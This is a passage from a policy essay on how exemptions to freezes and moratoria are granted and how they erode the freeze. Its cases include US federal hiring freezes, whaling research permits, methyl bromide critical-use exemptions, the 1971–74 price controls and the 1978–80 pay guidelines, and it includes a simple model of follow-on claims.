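GAO's *Recent Government-Wide Hiring Freezes Prove Ineffective in Managing Federal Employment* (1982) examined three freezes under President Jimmy Carter and one under President Ronald Reagan. GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress. Carter's freezes let agencies fill some vacancies in permanent full-time jobs and did not restrict most other hiring. The table shows what happened to employment.

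| Freeze | Share of new vacancies agencies could fill | Change in permanent full-time jobs | Change in part-time and temporary jobs | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to June 1977 | 75% | −9,354 | +67,412 | +58,058 |
| October 1978 to February 1979 | 50% | −22,968 | +7,331 | −15,637 |
| March 1980 to January 1981 | 50% | −8,874 | +18,626 | +9,752 |

The largest fall in permanent full-time jobs was only 1.2 percent. Most of the increase in other jobs came from seasonal hiring and higher staffing limits, so the table greatly overstates how far agencies replaced one kind of worker with another. But GAO found clear cases of such replacement. A federal commodity office in Kansas City hired temporary workers to do the jobs of permanent staff. It also spent $298,761 on overtime in about six months, and an official attributed $50,000 of that to the freeze. Other agencies used contractors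 for work their own employees could have done.

Substitutes for hiring, such as overtime, make it harder to judge an essential-need claim. If an office can cover a vacancy with overtime, the public still gets the service and the agency doesn't strictly need an exemption, but the freeze may save little or no money. The White House budget office, which ran the freezes, never worked out whether they saved anything after the cost of such substitutes.

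All four freezes exempted hiring for emergencies that threatened life or property. Two of Carter's also exempted staff essential to operations that directly protected human safety. Other standard exemptions, such as those for the Postal Service and senior political appointees, had nothing to do with urgency.

Agencies that wanted anything more had to ask the budget office. GAO found that the office based some decisions on its targets for job cuts instead of consistent assessments of need. In 1977 the health department asked to fill three-quarters of certain older vacancies, including jobs in patient care and fraud prevention. The budget office refused because the exemption would jeopardize the president's goals. It granted some other requests on the condition that the agency cut jobs elsewhere, which protects the overall target but doesn't establish whether the vacant job can wait.

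Reagan's early 1981 freeze covered almost all federal hiring for about seven weeks, and permanent full-time employment fell by 0.1 percent. Veterans' hospitals in three states couldn't replace police officers, telephone operators or the people who ran their boilers, so they paid other staff overtime. GAO thought some of these jobs should have qualified for the safety exemption, but the budget office insisted on considering exemptions for support jobs one hospital at a time. A law already required the budget office to let the hospitals fill the health-care positions Congress had funded, so freezing those positions was illegal.

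The tax agency could have argued for an exemption without any emergency, on the grounds that the 1980 and 1981 freezes lost more money than they saved. It estimated that it lost 445 staff-years of work by agents and auditors between October and March, and that this work would have brought in $222 million. Leaving the jobs empty saved $10.9 million. The agency had a reason to estimate high, and it may have collected some of the money later, but even a tenth of that revenue would have been about twice the savings.

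Trump froze federal civilian hiring again on January 20, 2025. He exempted military personnel and jobs related to immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and he said the freeze should not harm Social Security, Medicare or veterans' benefits. He was stricter with the tax agency, whose freeze would last until the Treasury Secretary decided to lift it. Trump later extended the general freeze to October 15.

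Exempting whole fields saves officials from reviewing many applications for exemptions, but a job's field is only a rough guide to its urgency. A public safety agency can fill a job that could wait, while an agency outside the exempt fields has to ask permission to fill one that can't. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, reported that about 317,000 employees left the government in 2025 and about 68,000 joined. Many of those who left had accepted offers to resign, so a hiring freeze was far from the only cause of the fall in staffing.

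### Work that makes the frozen activity safe

Some applicants say that the frozen activity will be dangerous unless they can continue their work. The gold order dealt with a simple case. A closed mine can flood or collapse, so the order let owners do the minimum work needed to keep the tunnels safe and accessible. That work produced no gold and couldn't wait until the war ended.

Preventive work is harder to judge because it can nearly always wait another day. During the 1980 hiring freeze, the federal office that monitored the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline couldn't fill four vacancies, including those for a pipeline engineer and a soils engineer. GAO found that, largely because of these vacancies, the office had not agreed with the operator on a way to detect the pipeline settling before it leaked. The office also had not established whether the earthquake monitoring system was reliable.

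Leaving the engineers' jobs empty during the freeze exposes the public to a higher risk for all those months, even if the pipeline doesn't leak, because the oil keeps flowing. An official should therefore ask how much the delay adds to the chance of an accident, and how bad the accident would be. In this case the freeze also saved the government nothing, because the operator reimbursed the office's costs.

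The urgency is much weaker when the freeze has stopped the dangerous activity. Suppose a laboratory wants to make a flu virus more transmissible to find out which equipment would contain it. If nobody else is making such viruses, nobody needs the answer until the pause ends, and the experiment creates the danger it is supposed to prevent. The MERS researchers had a better claim because people were catching that virus regardless of what happened in laboratories.

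The laboratory could reply that the government won't lift the pause until scientists know how to do the work safely, so somebody has to find out. It could also point out that the 2014 pause covered only federal funding. Scientists with other money could continue, although the government asked them to stop, and they would need good equipment. AI developers can make a similar case for safety research during a pause on training.

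These are good reasons to allow any safety work that doesn't involve the frozen experiment, such as testing the laboratory's equipment with a harmless virus or studying past accidents. Before the laboratory gets permission to make the dangerous virus, it should have to show that such methods can't answer the question and that the answer can't wait. Otherwise an exception for research could let people carry on much as before, as critics said scientific permits did during the whaling moratorium.

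Sometimes the frozen activity is what pays for the safety work. After the gold order, MacBoyle's Idaho Maryland mine was spending $75,000 a month on upkeep while the rock inside it swelled and crushed the timbers. As McKinney recounts, the Board decided in May 1943 to let the mine dig 7,800 tons of ore a month to help cover the cost. It could employ up to 200 men, all over 40, who were less likely to be of use to the army or to move to a copper mine. The limits were sensible, but by then the mine was too damaged to produce even the tonnage the Board allowed.

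## Who decides, and what limits bind the decision

Suppose the laundry applies for a higher price. If the owner decides, the answer will be yes. If a price office decides, the answer depends on the laundry's accounts and on how many other applications the office has to review. A committee of laundries and hospitals would know the trade better than any official, but its members would all gain or lose from the answer.

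An office can err by granting relief to people who don't need it or by refusing people who do. Most procedural choices reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

### Applicants, agencies and joint bodies

The voluntary American pay guidelines of 1978–80, which asked employers to hold raises to 7 percent in the first year, came to let employers decide for themselves whether one exception applied. According to Tanner and Converse's *The 1978-80 pay guidelines*, the Council on Wage and Price Stability at first allowed this tandem exception only if two groups' raises had matched exactly for six years. It received 177 requests in the first year. Then, on the advice of a committee of labor, management and public members, it accepted raises that had been "substantially equivalent", even between groups in different industries. It also let employers apply the exception themselves if they notified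 the council.

Requests fell to 19 in the second year. More workers probably got tandem raises than before, since the test was looser and no official had to agree, but the count of requests no longer reflected this. Self-certification works well for facts that are easy to check later, such as how many people a firm employs, but badly when the answer depends on judgment.

An agency that runs the whole freeze has more reason to refuse exemptions. In the last phase of the 1971–74 controls, a committee of three Cost of Living Council officials decided most price exceptions after a short oral summary from the staff, and sent cases that might set a precedent to a higher group. But the officials heard mostly from applicants. Rigby points out that a request for an exception has no opposing party, so nobody has the job of finding its flaws.

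The Pay Board, which controlled wages after the 1971 freeze, was a joint body of 15 business, labor and public members. Members of such a board know the industries they judge and can help persuade their own side to accept a decision, but they may also be judging their friends. The Pay Board's members included officers of the Teamsters and the Steelworkers, and managers from General Electric and Continental Oil. Joint bodies also depend on their members' willingness to stay, and labor representatives walked out of the Pay Board in March 1972.

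### Whaling: each government issues its own permits

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, a body of member governments, voted to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Its founding treaty lets any member government issue "special permits" to kill whales for scientific research and decide how many may be killed. The treaty also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so selling the meat does not by itself break the rules. The Commission can review and criticize a permit but can't refuse one.

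Japan first used another way out, a formal objection, which the treaty allows and which freed it from the decision altogether. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, Japan withdrew the objection under pressure from the United States. It then turned to permits. The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* gives these figures for Japan's Antarctic hunt:

| Season | Whales killed | Legal basis |
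|---|---|---|
| 1986/87 | 1,941 | Objection |
| 1987/88 | 273 | Permit |
| 1995/96 | 440 | Permit |
| 2004/05 | 441 | Permit |
| 2005/06 | 866 | Permit |
| 2008/09 | 681 | Permit |

Japan's change from whaling under objection to whaling under permit cut its catch by 86 percent in a year, but the catch more than tripled over the next 18 years. Japan also began a permit hunt in the North Pacific, which grew from 21 whales in 1994 to 377 in 2005, including catches in its coastal waters. The International Whaling Commission (1999) "continued to call on" Japan to stop issuing permits for this hunt, with no visible effect.

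Iceland, which had not objected to the moratorium, also used permits. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), another campaigners' account, Iceland caught about 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan.

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2014, by 12 votes to 4, that Japan's Antarctic whaling program was not "for purposes of scientific research". The judges asked whether the program's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated scientific aims, and did not try to establish Japan's motives. They found that Japan had not properly justified its target of about 850 minke whales a year, had given little thought to methods that don't kill whales, and had kept the same aims even when its catch fell far below the target. The court ordered Japan to revoke the program's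 permits and issue no more.

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic for one season, then started a new program with a target of 333 minke whales a year. The lawsuit reduced the target considerably, but Japan still decided whether to approve its own next application. Another government would have had to sue again to challenge that decision.

In 2016 the Commission adopted a resolution on permits, which the International Whaling Commission's *Summary of Main Outcomes, Decisions and Required Actions* (2016) describes as "improving the review process". A resolution can't take away the power to issue permits, which the treaty gives to governments. The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* therefore overstated the change when it reported that a standing committee would in future issue them, with the applicant country only an observer.

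A strict joint body can only restrain applicants who would rather accept its decisions than opt out or leave. Even if the Commission had had a veto from the start, Japan could have kept its objection, as Norway did. Norway killed 647 minke whales under its objection in 2003, more than Japan took in the Antarctic that season. Japan could also have left, as it did in 2019. Hakai Magazine reports that Japan then authorized commercial whaling in its own waters, where the catch has since dipped below 300 whales a year.

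### Methyl bromide: governments review each other's requests

Farmers used methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in soil. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for a few permitted uses. This phase-out differs from a temporary freeze because everyone expects the activity to end, but its exemptions still show what joint review can do.

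A strawberry grower who still wanted the gas applied to the national government, which could nominate the use as "critical". The government had to show that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption, that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, and that people were working on alternatives. An international committee of experts examined the nomination and could recommend a smaller amount. All the treaty's member governments then had to agree before the grower got an exemption, which usually covered a single year.

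The United States was by far the largest applicant. The table shows how much the member governments authorized it to use, in metric tons and as a share of its 1991 consumption.

| Year | Authorized tonnage | Share of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2013 | 562 | 2% |
| 2015 | 377 | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 0 | 0% |

Exemptions were generous at first. Governments argued so much about the first American request that they needed a special meeting in 2004, and they still allowed more than a third of the old level. But they limited new production and imports to 30 percent of the old level, so some of the gas had to come from stockpiles.

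So exemptions can shrink even when the applicant is powerful. It is less clear how much of the decline came from the procedure. Growers found other fumigants and other ways to grow strawberries, and they might have done so more slowly with permanent exemptions. Having to prove every year that no alternative exists gives growers a reason to look at the alternatives, and it gives the experts a yearly chance to point out one that a neighboring country already uses.

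A rough comparison is the methyl bromide that exporters and border authorities use to treat goods against pests, which the treaty's phase-out never covered. Nobody has to nominate or renew those uses, and the world still uses roughly 10,000 tons a year for them, while the uses that governments had to defend every year have nearly disappeared. Part of the difference is that border treatments have fewer substitutes and trade has grown.

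### Proof, delay and silence

In 1971–74 applicants had to prove their own cases without knowing exactly what would count as proof. The published rule mentioned only "serious hardship or gross inequity". Internally, officials looked at things like whether a firm had enough cash to pay its debts, whether its return on investment was falling, and how a refusal would affect local jobs and its suppliers. The public did not know these criteria, Rigby notes, so a firm with a good claim could easily send the wrong evidence.

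The council of 1978–80 set much more specific tests. An employer who wanted larger raises because of a labor shortage had to show that vacancies had risen, that they took longer to fill, and that starting pay for those jobs had climbed abnormally. At first the local employment office also had to certify the shortage. Those offices handled few of the skilled jobs in question, so their certification was worth little, and the council dropped the requirement.

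Under another exception, unions and employers could trade changes in work rules for higher pay, as long as the raise cost no more than the changes saved. The council accepted a forecast of the savings for the coming year. Tanner and Converse report that it made no arrangement to check the forecast afterwards. Unions and employers could therefore get a raise approved without delivering the savings they had promised.

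An office can also invite objections to a request for an exemption. After the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminum in 2018, importers could ask the Commerce Department to exclude particular products, and American producers could object. These were exceptions to a tax rather than a freeze, but the procedure is similar. The department was far more likely to approve a request that nobody opposed. An objection can tell officials something they would struggle to find out themselves, such as that a producer can supply the same steel. But a producer may also object simply to make a competitor's customer pay more.

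A deadline for deciding applications matters most when the office misses it, because the undecided applications are then approved or refused by default. Suppose 100 firms apply for exemptions and half deserve them. By the deadline, the office has decided 60 cases, all correctly, and half of the remaining 40 firms deserve exemptions. Default approval would exempt 20 undeserving firms, while default refusal would leave 20 deserving firms without exemptions.

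Treating a missed deadline as approval can encourage applicants to submit confusing files that take longer to review, while treating it as refusal means an overworked office can turn people down without giving reasons. The council of 1978–80 aimed to decide cases within 20 days but took about 40, so a strict deadline would have settled many of them by default.

If the deadline starts only when the application is complete, applicants have less reason to submit confusing files. Interim relief, which the oil program used, can protect a deserving applicant until a decision is made. Under the steel tariffs, by contrast, importers paid the tariff while they waited and could claim it back if the department approved their request. That suits a firm with plenty of cash, but the laundry with five months of savings might fail before it could collect a refund.

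### Reasons and appeals

The agencies of 1971–74 published their decisions on exceptions, but usually without findings or an explanation. Many decisions came out of informal talks between staff and company representatives, so the published text did not show what had persuaded the agency. Critics complained of a "secret law" that only officials and certain Washington lawyers knew. Rigby also records the claim that the only way to get action was to talk to a staff member off the record.

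Officials reasonably worried that public hearings would leak news of a price increase before it took effect, and that buyers and sellers would act on it. That justified keeping a case private until the decision, but it doesn't explain why nobody could read the reasons afterwards. The rare hearings didn't inspire much confidence either. By September 1972 the Price Commission, which controlled prices after the first freeze, had allowed $10 billion in price increases without a hearing on any of them. When it finally held one, on car prices, its chairman announced beforehand that he had decided to refuse the increase.

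When an office publishes the reasons for its exemption decisions, a firm can see whether its case resembles one that succeeded. This should discourage hopeless applications and help applicants with good claims. Applicants also learn what to say, so the office has to check facts more carefully, but it no longer has to explain the rules to each applicant separately.

Appeals under the Nixon controls often went to the same official who had made the first decision, so applicants had little reason to appeal. Courts reviewing individual cases had almost no record to examine and, because they valued flexibility, invariably upheld the agencies.

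In 1978–80 employers appealed 30 of the council's 66 denials, and the council fully reversed 20 of those decisions. Tanner and Converse say that these employers were able to demonstrate their case on appeal, and perhaps they were. But if two-thirds of appeals succeed, either the first decisions were poor or persistence helps, and employers who accepted a denial may have deserved relief just as much.

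Appeals usually challenge refusals, because the applicant knows about a refusal and has a strong reason to fight it. People harmed by a grant may never hear of it, and if they do, agencies sometimes argue that they can't challenge a waiver given to somebody else. An appeals system open only to applicants can correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful grants.

### Caps and expiry dates

The Pay Board's standard raise was 5.5 percent, and no exception could add more than 1.5 percentage points. A group that qualified could therefore get at most 7 percent, however far its pay was behind that of other workers. The bus drivers on $20 an hour could get $1.10 under the standard and another 30 cents as an exception.

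The cap limits the damage from wrong decisions. If a fifth of all workers get the full 1.5-point exception, the average permitted raise goes up from 5.5 to 5.8 percent. If every worker gets it, the average is 7 percent. Officials can work out this worst case before they read any applications. The cap also weakens the chain of comparisons between drivers and mechanics, because no group can win more than 1.5 points above the standard.

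The same cap is too small for a group with a large and genuine grievance, and like the 10 percent allowance of 1951, it gives negotiators a number to aim for. It also depends on honest measurement. Weber (1974) notes in *Labor-Management Relations in a Controlled and Rationed Economy* that the parties could turn an 8 percent increase into a 6 percent one by changing how an employer funds its pension promises, which would make an illegal raise legal under a 7 percent limit. The cap did not restrain every powerful union either, since the Pay Board approved a large coal settlement in November 1971, within days of the end of the freeze.

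The 1978–80 program adopted many of the Pay Board's grounds for relief but not its cap. The program's recorded exceptions ranged from less than 1 percent to more than 20 percent.

Officials could cap the total relief they grant, for example at 50 building permits during a moratorium, and give the permits to the strongest applicants. The cap protects the freeze even if every applicant has a persuasive case. But the fifty-first applicant may have a better claim than the first, so officials must either wait and compare everyone or hold some permits back.

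Expiry dates limit how long a mistaken exemption lasts. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships' discharges from its water-pollution permits because, as an official later explained, it did not think the matter important. Nothing in the exemption required the agency to review it. Coglianese and colleagues recount that ships then released ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades, bringing in zebra mussels and other invasive species. By 1995, contaminated discharges from ships were costing the country up to an estimated $17 billion a year.

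Renewals take time, so it makes sense to require them only where the facts are likely to change. The gold mines that supplied smelters during the war needed an exception only until the smelters had enough ore. The laundry whose price was frozen two weeks too early needs a one-time correction, and making its owner prove the same facts every three months would achieve nothing.

### Who gets relief

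Weber, who had served on the Pay Board, reports that under the Nixon controls, the larger the bargaining unit, the higher the average settlement the authorities approved. He thinks large units argued their claims more skillfully and could cause more disruption if refused. The big unions also had members on the board. Unions benefited from hiring a lawyer, preferably one in Washington, because rules that seemed simple to the people who wrote them confused local shop stewards.

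He gives no figures, and large units might have won larger raises even without controls. But his account is credible partly because he helped run the system and had no obvious reason to make it look unfair.

Small businesses had a similar problem. A National Association of Manufacturers survey, which Rigby cites, put the average cost of complying with the controls at $26,854 for companies with revenues under $50 million and $174,865 for larger ones. That is about 0.5% of sales for a company with revenues of $5 million, but less than 0.02% for one with revenues of $1 billion. The association had an interest in high estimates, and the figures cover all compliance, but applying for an exception adds a similar kind of cost.

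Tanner and Converse likewise found that applicants in 1978–80 were generally large corporations. This is weaker evidence of an advantage because the council normally accepted requests only from companies with at least 1,000 employees or for union contracts covering at least that many workers. Smaller employers often had permission to apply an exception themselves.

The effect of political connections is harder to study, since a well-connected firm may also have better lawyers and a better case. The exceptions process of 1971–74 drew allegations of corruption, and the Watergate Special Prosecutor investigated at least one set of them. The statistical evidence comes from the tariffs. From 2018 to 2020, American companies made about 53,000 requests to exclude Chinese goods from new tariffs, and the US Trade Representative denied 87 percent. The finance scholar Veljko Fotak and three colleagues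 compared the outcomes with companies' political spending. Companies that had supported Republicans, who held the White House, were more likely to succeed, and those that had supported Democrats were less likely to.

The quality of lawyers alone can't easily explain that pattern, because firms that give to Democrats can hire good lawyers too. But the pattern doesn't show that any particular official traded an exclusion for a donation. Some firms may give to Republicans because of their industry or region, and industries and regions may differ in how badly they need Chinese parts. The steel and aluminum exclusions raised similar concerns. In 2019 the Commerce Department's inspector general warned of an appearance of improper influence after officials held unrecorded conversations with interested parties. President Trump closed that process in February 2025, saying that exclusions had undermined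 the tariffs.

### Favoritism and the case for discretion

Rao (2021), in *The Hedgehog & the Fox in Administrative Law*, calls waivers and exemptions "an insider's game". From 2017 to 2019 she ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and she is a critic of agencies' power in general. She argues that if the firms best able to fight a rule win an exemption, they stop fighting it, and may even come to like a burden that falls on their competitors. Officials can therefore easily weaken the opposition to a bad rule by exempting these firms, which leaves those without relief less able to fight it.

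Exempting the five largest bakeries from a freeze could make it last longer than it should. The small bakeries would still suffer, but the large ones, which have lobbyists, would no longer have a reason to push for its end.

Coglianese and colleagues used software to count words across federal statutes and regulations, and found about one word that relieves someone of an obligation for every five or six that impose one. The count doesn't measure how much relief there is, since a single "except" may free an entire industry while a long waiver clause may never be used. Their more relevant finding here is that when an American agency imposes an obligation, it usually has to give notice and justify itself in ways that courts can examine closely, but it often has much more freedom when it lifts one.

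They don't conclude that agencies should stop granting relief, which can spare people pointless costs and save officials' time. Rao also accepts that some exemptions do good, such as those that spare small firms a disproportionate burden. No drafter could have foreseen the half-price rolls and the roadworks, so the baker depends on somebody having the discretion to consider his case.

Powerful groups would keep some influence even if officials had no discretion, because they can get the general rules changed. According to Weber, unions won their main disputes with the Nixon controls through Congress and the courts. In one dispute, Congress had told the controllers to exempt low-paid workers, and the Cost of Living Council exempted those earning less than $1.90 an hour. A court found that threshold too low, the council raised it to $2.75, and Congress later set it at $3.50.

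But influence of this kind did far less harm than a private favor. The argument took place in public, and the result covered every worker below the line, including those with no union or lawyer. In May 1972 the council also used a general exemption to help small businesses. It released most firms with 60 or fewer employees from the controls, so their owners no longer had to prove anything except the firm's size.

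## How exceptions weaken a freeze, and how much

Erosion is the part of a freeze's effect that is lost because of relief from it. Suppose a town freezes the wages of its 1,000 workers, who all earn $20 an hour. The hospital can't fill its vacancies, so an official lets it pay ten nurses $2 more an hour. Average pay in the town rises by two cents an hour, or 0.1 percent. This increase is *leakage*, the erosion that comes from the exempted activity itself.

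Leakage is fairly easy to count, but the nurses' raise can also weaken the freeze indirectly. The hospital's technicians, who used to earn the same as the nurses, make a *follow-on claim* for $2 as well. Another employer expects vacancies but has none yet, and the official decides that this is close enough to a shortage. After a few more decisions like that, the ground for relief covers half the employers in town, an expansion called *category drift*. By now the office receives 200 applications a month and can examine only 50, so it approves the rest after a glance or leaves them waiting. Workers who got nothing may conclude that the freeze doesn't apply to them and stop observing it.

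The exceptions office for the American oil controls ran out of capacity in 1979. An overloaded office may also stop making careful distinctions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a post on a law professors' blog, gives an example from the US Supreme Court. The court once came within one vote of eliminating the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the justices thought the test for obscenity was so hard to apply.

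The loss of consent is harder to document. VQR's essay on the 1970s controls argues that a freeze's injustices make vivid news while its benefits are abstract, so press coverage creates pressure for individual relief, then for looser rules, and eventually for an end to the controls. That seems plausible, but events don't have to follow this order. In July 1973 the government released nearly all food from the price freeze after granting very few individual exceptions.

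### Losses that exceptions don't cause

Some relief raises prices or wages without weakening the freeze. If a freeze begins during a bakery's half-price sale and an official lets the bakery end the sale, the price of rolls doubles, but nobody imposed the freeze to keep rolls at half price. A fair test is whether the people who wrote the freeze would have allowed the increase if they had thought of the case. Applicants can abuse this test, because most of them can describe the freeze's purpose in a way that excludes them. But without such a test, every correction of a mistake would count as weakening the freeze.

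The nurses are a harder case, because the town did mean to hold wages down. The harm done by their raise depends on what the hospital would have done after a refusal. It might have promoted all ten to "senior nurse", much as employers used promotions in the Second World War, and their pay would have risen anyway. Or it might have closed a ward. The raise is a pure loss to the freeze only if the hospital would have managed at the old wage, and the official usually can't know that.

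A freeze can also fail without any exceptions. VQR's essay blames the failure of the 1970s controls partly on imports, whose prices Washington couldn't set. It adds that services are harder to monitor than goods, and that new products arrived too quickly for officials to find a reliable standard for their prices. Firms also evaded the rules because officials continuously monitored only the largest companies. Anyone who blames exceptions for a freeze's collapse has to show that it would have lasted longer without them.

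### A simple model of follow-on claims

Purely as an illustration, suppose officials receive *N* first requests, which people would have made anyway. Officials approve a share *p* of all requests, and each approval leads to an average of *k* follow-on requests.

With 100 first requests, an approval rate of 90 percent and half a follow-on claim per grant, officials grant 90 requests, which produce 45 more. They grant about 40 of those, which produce about 20 more, and so on. Each round is *pk* times the size of the one before. If *pk* is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the total number of requests is

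*N* / (1 − *pk*).

In this example, the total is 100 / (1 − 0.45), or about 182. If *pk* is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink and the total has no limit. Each case in the table starts with 100 first requests.

| Approval rate (*p*) | Follow-on claims per grant (*k*) | *pk* | Total requests | Total grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 182 | 164 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.12 | 114 | 11 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.60 | 250 | 125 |
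| 70% | 1.2 | 0.84 | 625 | 438 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.96 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.08 | No limit | No limit |

A high approval rate does little harm if grants rarely lead to other claims, but if they often do, a small rise in the rate can greatly increase the number of grants. If each grant leads to 1.2 further claims on average, officials who approve 80 percent of requests end up making more than four times as many grants as officials who approve 70 percent.

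The value of *k* depends mostly on the reason for the exemption. It is probably near zero for hardship claims like the laundry's. For the drivers and mechanics it was at least 1, because each raise gave another group a claim.

A short freeze can survive a rate of follow-on claims that would eventually overwhelm a long one. At 90 percent approval and 1.2 follow-on claims per grant, each round of requests is only 8 percent larger than the last, and it takes ten rounds for the number of requests per round to double. If a round takes 40 days, that is more than a year. A 90-day freeze would end during the third round, after about 325 requests.

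Among other simplifications, the model treats *p* and *k* as fixed, although officials may become stricter as claims pile up or more lenient as they tire of arguing. It also doesn't account for the limited number of workers in a town, so "no limit" in practice means that everyone gets a raise, perhaps more than once.

The 1971 freeze can't show how large *k* is in practice because officials approved only about one request in a thousand. Even if each grant had led to 50 follow-on claims, the total would have risen by only about 5 percent. A better test would need a program that approved a much larger share of requests.

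### The pay guidelines of 1978–80

In October 1978 President Jimmy Carter asked employers to hold raises to an average of 7 percent a year. Compliance was voluntary, but an employer that ignored the request risked bad publicity and might lose the chance to bid on federal contracts of $5 million or more. The program was a ceiling rather than a freeze, but the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which ran it, kept unusually good records of the exceptions it granted.

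The guidelines already had some flexibility because the 7 percent applied to the average raise in a group of employees. A firm with 10 engineers and 90 other workers on equal pay could give the engineers 16 percent and everyone else 6 percent. Tanner and Converse explain that such differences strained firms' internal pay structures, so the council let employers request exceptions for the engineers alone.

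The table shows the council's decisions. The last two rows cover only the 503 requests for which it had figures on both pay and employees.

| | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 684 | 358 | 1,042 |
| Approved in full | 505 (73.8%) | 264 (73.7%) | 769 (73.8%) |
| Approved in part | 17 (2.5%) | 31 (8.7%) | 48 (4.6%) |
| Denied | 58 (8.5%) | 8 (2.2%) | 66 (6.3%) |
| Closed or withdrawn | 104 (15.2%) | 55 (15.3%) | 159 (15.3%) |
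| Employees who could get the extra raise | 584,685 | 748,768 | |
| Average extra raise, in percentage points | 1.5 | 2.8 | |

The council approved, at least in part, nearly 93 percent of the 883 requests it decided. Appeals overturned 22 of the 66 denials at least in part, which left 44 outright refusals in two years.

The council did not approve a larger share of requests in full, even though denials fell from 8.5 to 2.2 percent. Partial approvals rose by almost exactly as much as denials fell. The council may have become more willing to compromise, or applicants may have learned what to ask for. Staff sometimes told a company that the council would refuse its request and suggested a smaller one.

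At such a high approval rate, the model predicts runaway growth if each grant produces more than about 1.1 follow-on claims. Recorded requests instead fell by nearly half. Even if every second-year request had been a follow-on claim from one of the first year's 522 full or partial approvals, that would be only 0.7 claims per grant. The calculation is rough because follow-on claims could also arise within a year, and it misses relief that employers gave themselves, which is a serious gap.

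### How much pay leaked out

The exceptions allowed very little extra pay overall. In the first year, 584,685 employees could get an average of 1.5 percentage points more than the guideline allowed. If they earned average wages, the extra equaled the entire pay of about 8,800 workers, or about 0.01 percent of the nation's pay. In the second year, 748,768 employees could get an average of 2.8 points more, or about 0.03 percent of the nation's pay. Both percentages are slightly overstated because they are based on the 1971 workforce of about 78 million, which had grown by 1979.

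For a worker who earned $300 a week, 0.03 percent is nine cents. If the exceptions' only effect had been to raise pay directly by these amounts, it would have been too small to detect in the national statistics.

The requests with missing figures can't change these estimates much. The 503 requests covered groups with about 1.75 million employees, out of roughly 2 million across all requests. The workers who got exceptions may have earned more than average, since many were engineers or computer specialists, but the estimates would still be tiny if doubled. Some employers also paid less than the council had approved.

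The number of exceptions is a poor guide to their effect. One request covered two employees and another covered 150,000.

### How the grounds for relief widened

The council began with four grounds for an exception: a traditional link between two groups' raises (the tandem exception), an acute labor shortage, savings from new work rules, and "gross inequity or undue hardship". The tests for tandem raises and labor shortages were strict at first, but if an employer's request failed them, the council could still consider it under gross inequity as a "near" tandem or a "near" labor shortage.

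Gross inequity became the largest category in both years, with 45 percent of all cases. About 24 percent of its claims involved a near shortage and 20 percent a near tandem, though some may have involved both. An employer that failed a precise test could therefore try again under a vague one. That may often have been fair, because a pay link that held for five years and eleven months is hardly different from one that held for six years. But it meant that employers could no longer tell from the strict tests what the council would refuse.

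The tandem test then became looser, and the council let employers apply it without approval. The test could now also cover raises that an employer had regularly set from a survey of local pay, so many more employers could plausibly claim that their raises had always followed someone else's.

The catch-up exception came from a flaw in the guidelines. Some union contracts had automatic cost-of-living clauses, and in the first year the council counted these by assuming 6 percent inflation. Suppose prices rose by 13 percent and a clause matched them in full. The union could add a 1 percent raise, and the council would count the total as 7 percent although the workers got 14. Workers without such a clause could get only 7 percent. If both groups started at $8 an hour, the first would end the year at $9.12 and the second at $8.56.

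In the first year, the council reviewed about 35 requests from groups that had fallen behind in this way, treating them as gross inequities. In October 1979 it made catching up a separate ground for relief, and 86 requests followed in the second year. By then catch-up claims were nearly a quarter of all requests.

This is category drift by any mechanical definition, since one person's special case became a standing category. It also corrected a real error. The council learned from the first-year cases that many employers shared a problem, and a general category was a sensible response. Counting cost-of-living clauses at close to the actual rate of inflation would have been better still, but that would have meant telling unions to give up raises their contracts promised.

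Most of the follow-on claims in this program arose from general rules rather than from other individual exceptions. The most common tandem claim came from workers who usually got the same raise as a group whose contract predated the guidelines and was therefore exempt. Supervisors complained that the people they supervised now earned nearly as much as they did, often because of a cost-of-living clause. A council that refused every individual exception would still have faced these claims, because a grandfather clause also allows some workers larger raises than others.

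The oil controls are a more extreme case of drift. ACUS found that the exceptions office, which was supposed to relieve the pressures of the control system, came to design many of that system's rules. Its informal procedures made sense in an emergency, but the courts kept excusing them as emergency measures when there was no emergency.

### Fewer requests, more relief

Requests to the pay council fell from 684 in the first year to 358 in the second, but total relief rose. Judging by the cases with figures, the number of employees who could get an extra raise went up by more than a quarter and the average extra raise nearly doubled, so the second year's relief was about 2.4 times the first year's.

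The ceiling on raises was also higher in the second year. From October 1979 the council allowed 8 percent for groups without cost-of-living clauses, and in March 1980 it replaced the 7 percent standard with a range of 7.5 to 9.5 percent for everybody. Employers who could pay what they wanted without an exception had no reason to ask for one. If the higher standard raised average pay by only half a percentage point, it added more than 15 times as much to pay as the year's recorded exceptions did.

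Other relief no longer appeared in the count. Employers stopped applying for tandem exceptions because they could grant these to themselves. The council also closed 159 requests without a decision, usually because they covered fewer than 100 people, and told those employers they could apply the exception themselves and keep the paperwork.

The council had good reasons to let applicants decide the smallest cases themselves. It had only 18 labor economists and analysts to review exceptions, and even without those cases the reviews took longer than planned. But an office that does this stops learning how much relief it allows. The guidelines had become easier to live with mainly because they required less. A later reader who saw only the falling number of requests would not know that, and might think employers had lost interest in escaping the guidelines.

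### Whether inflation forced the changes

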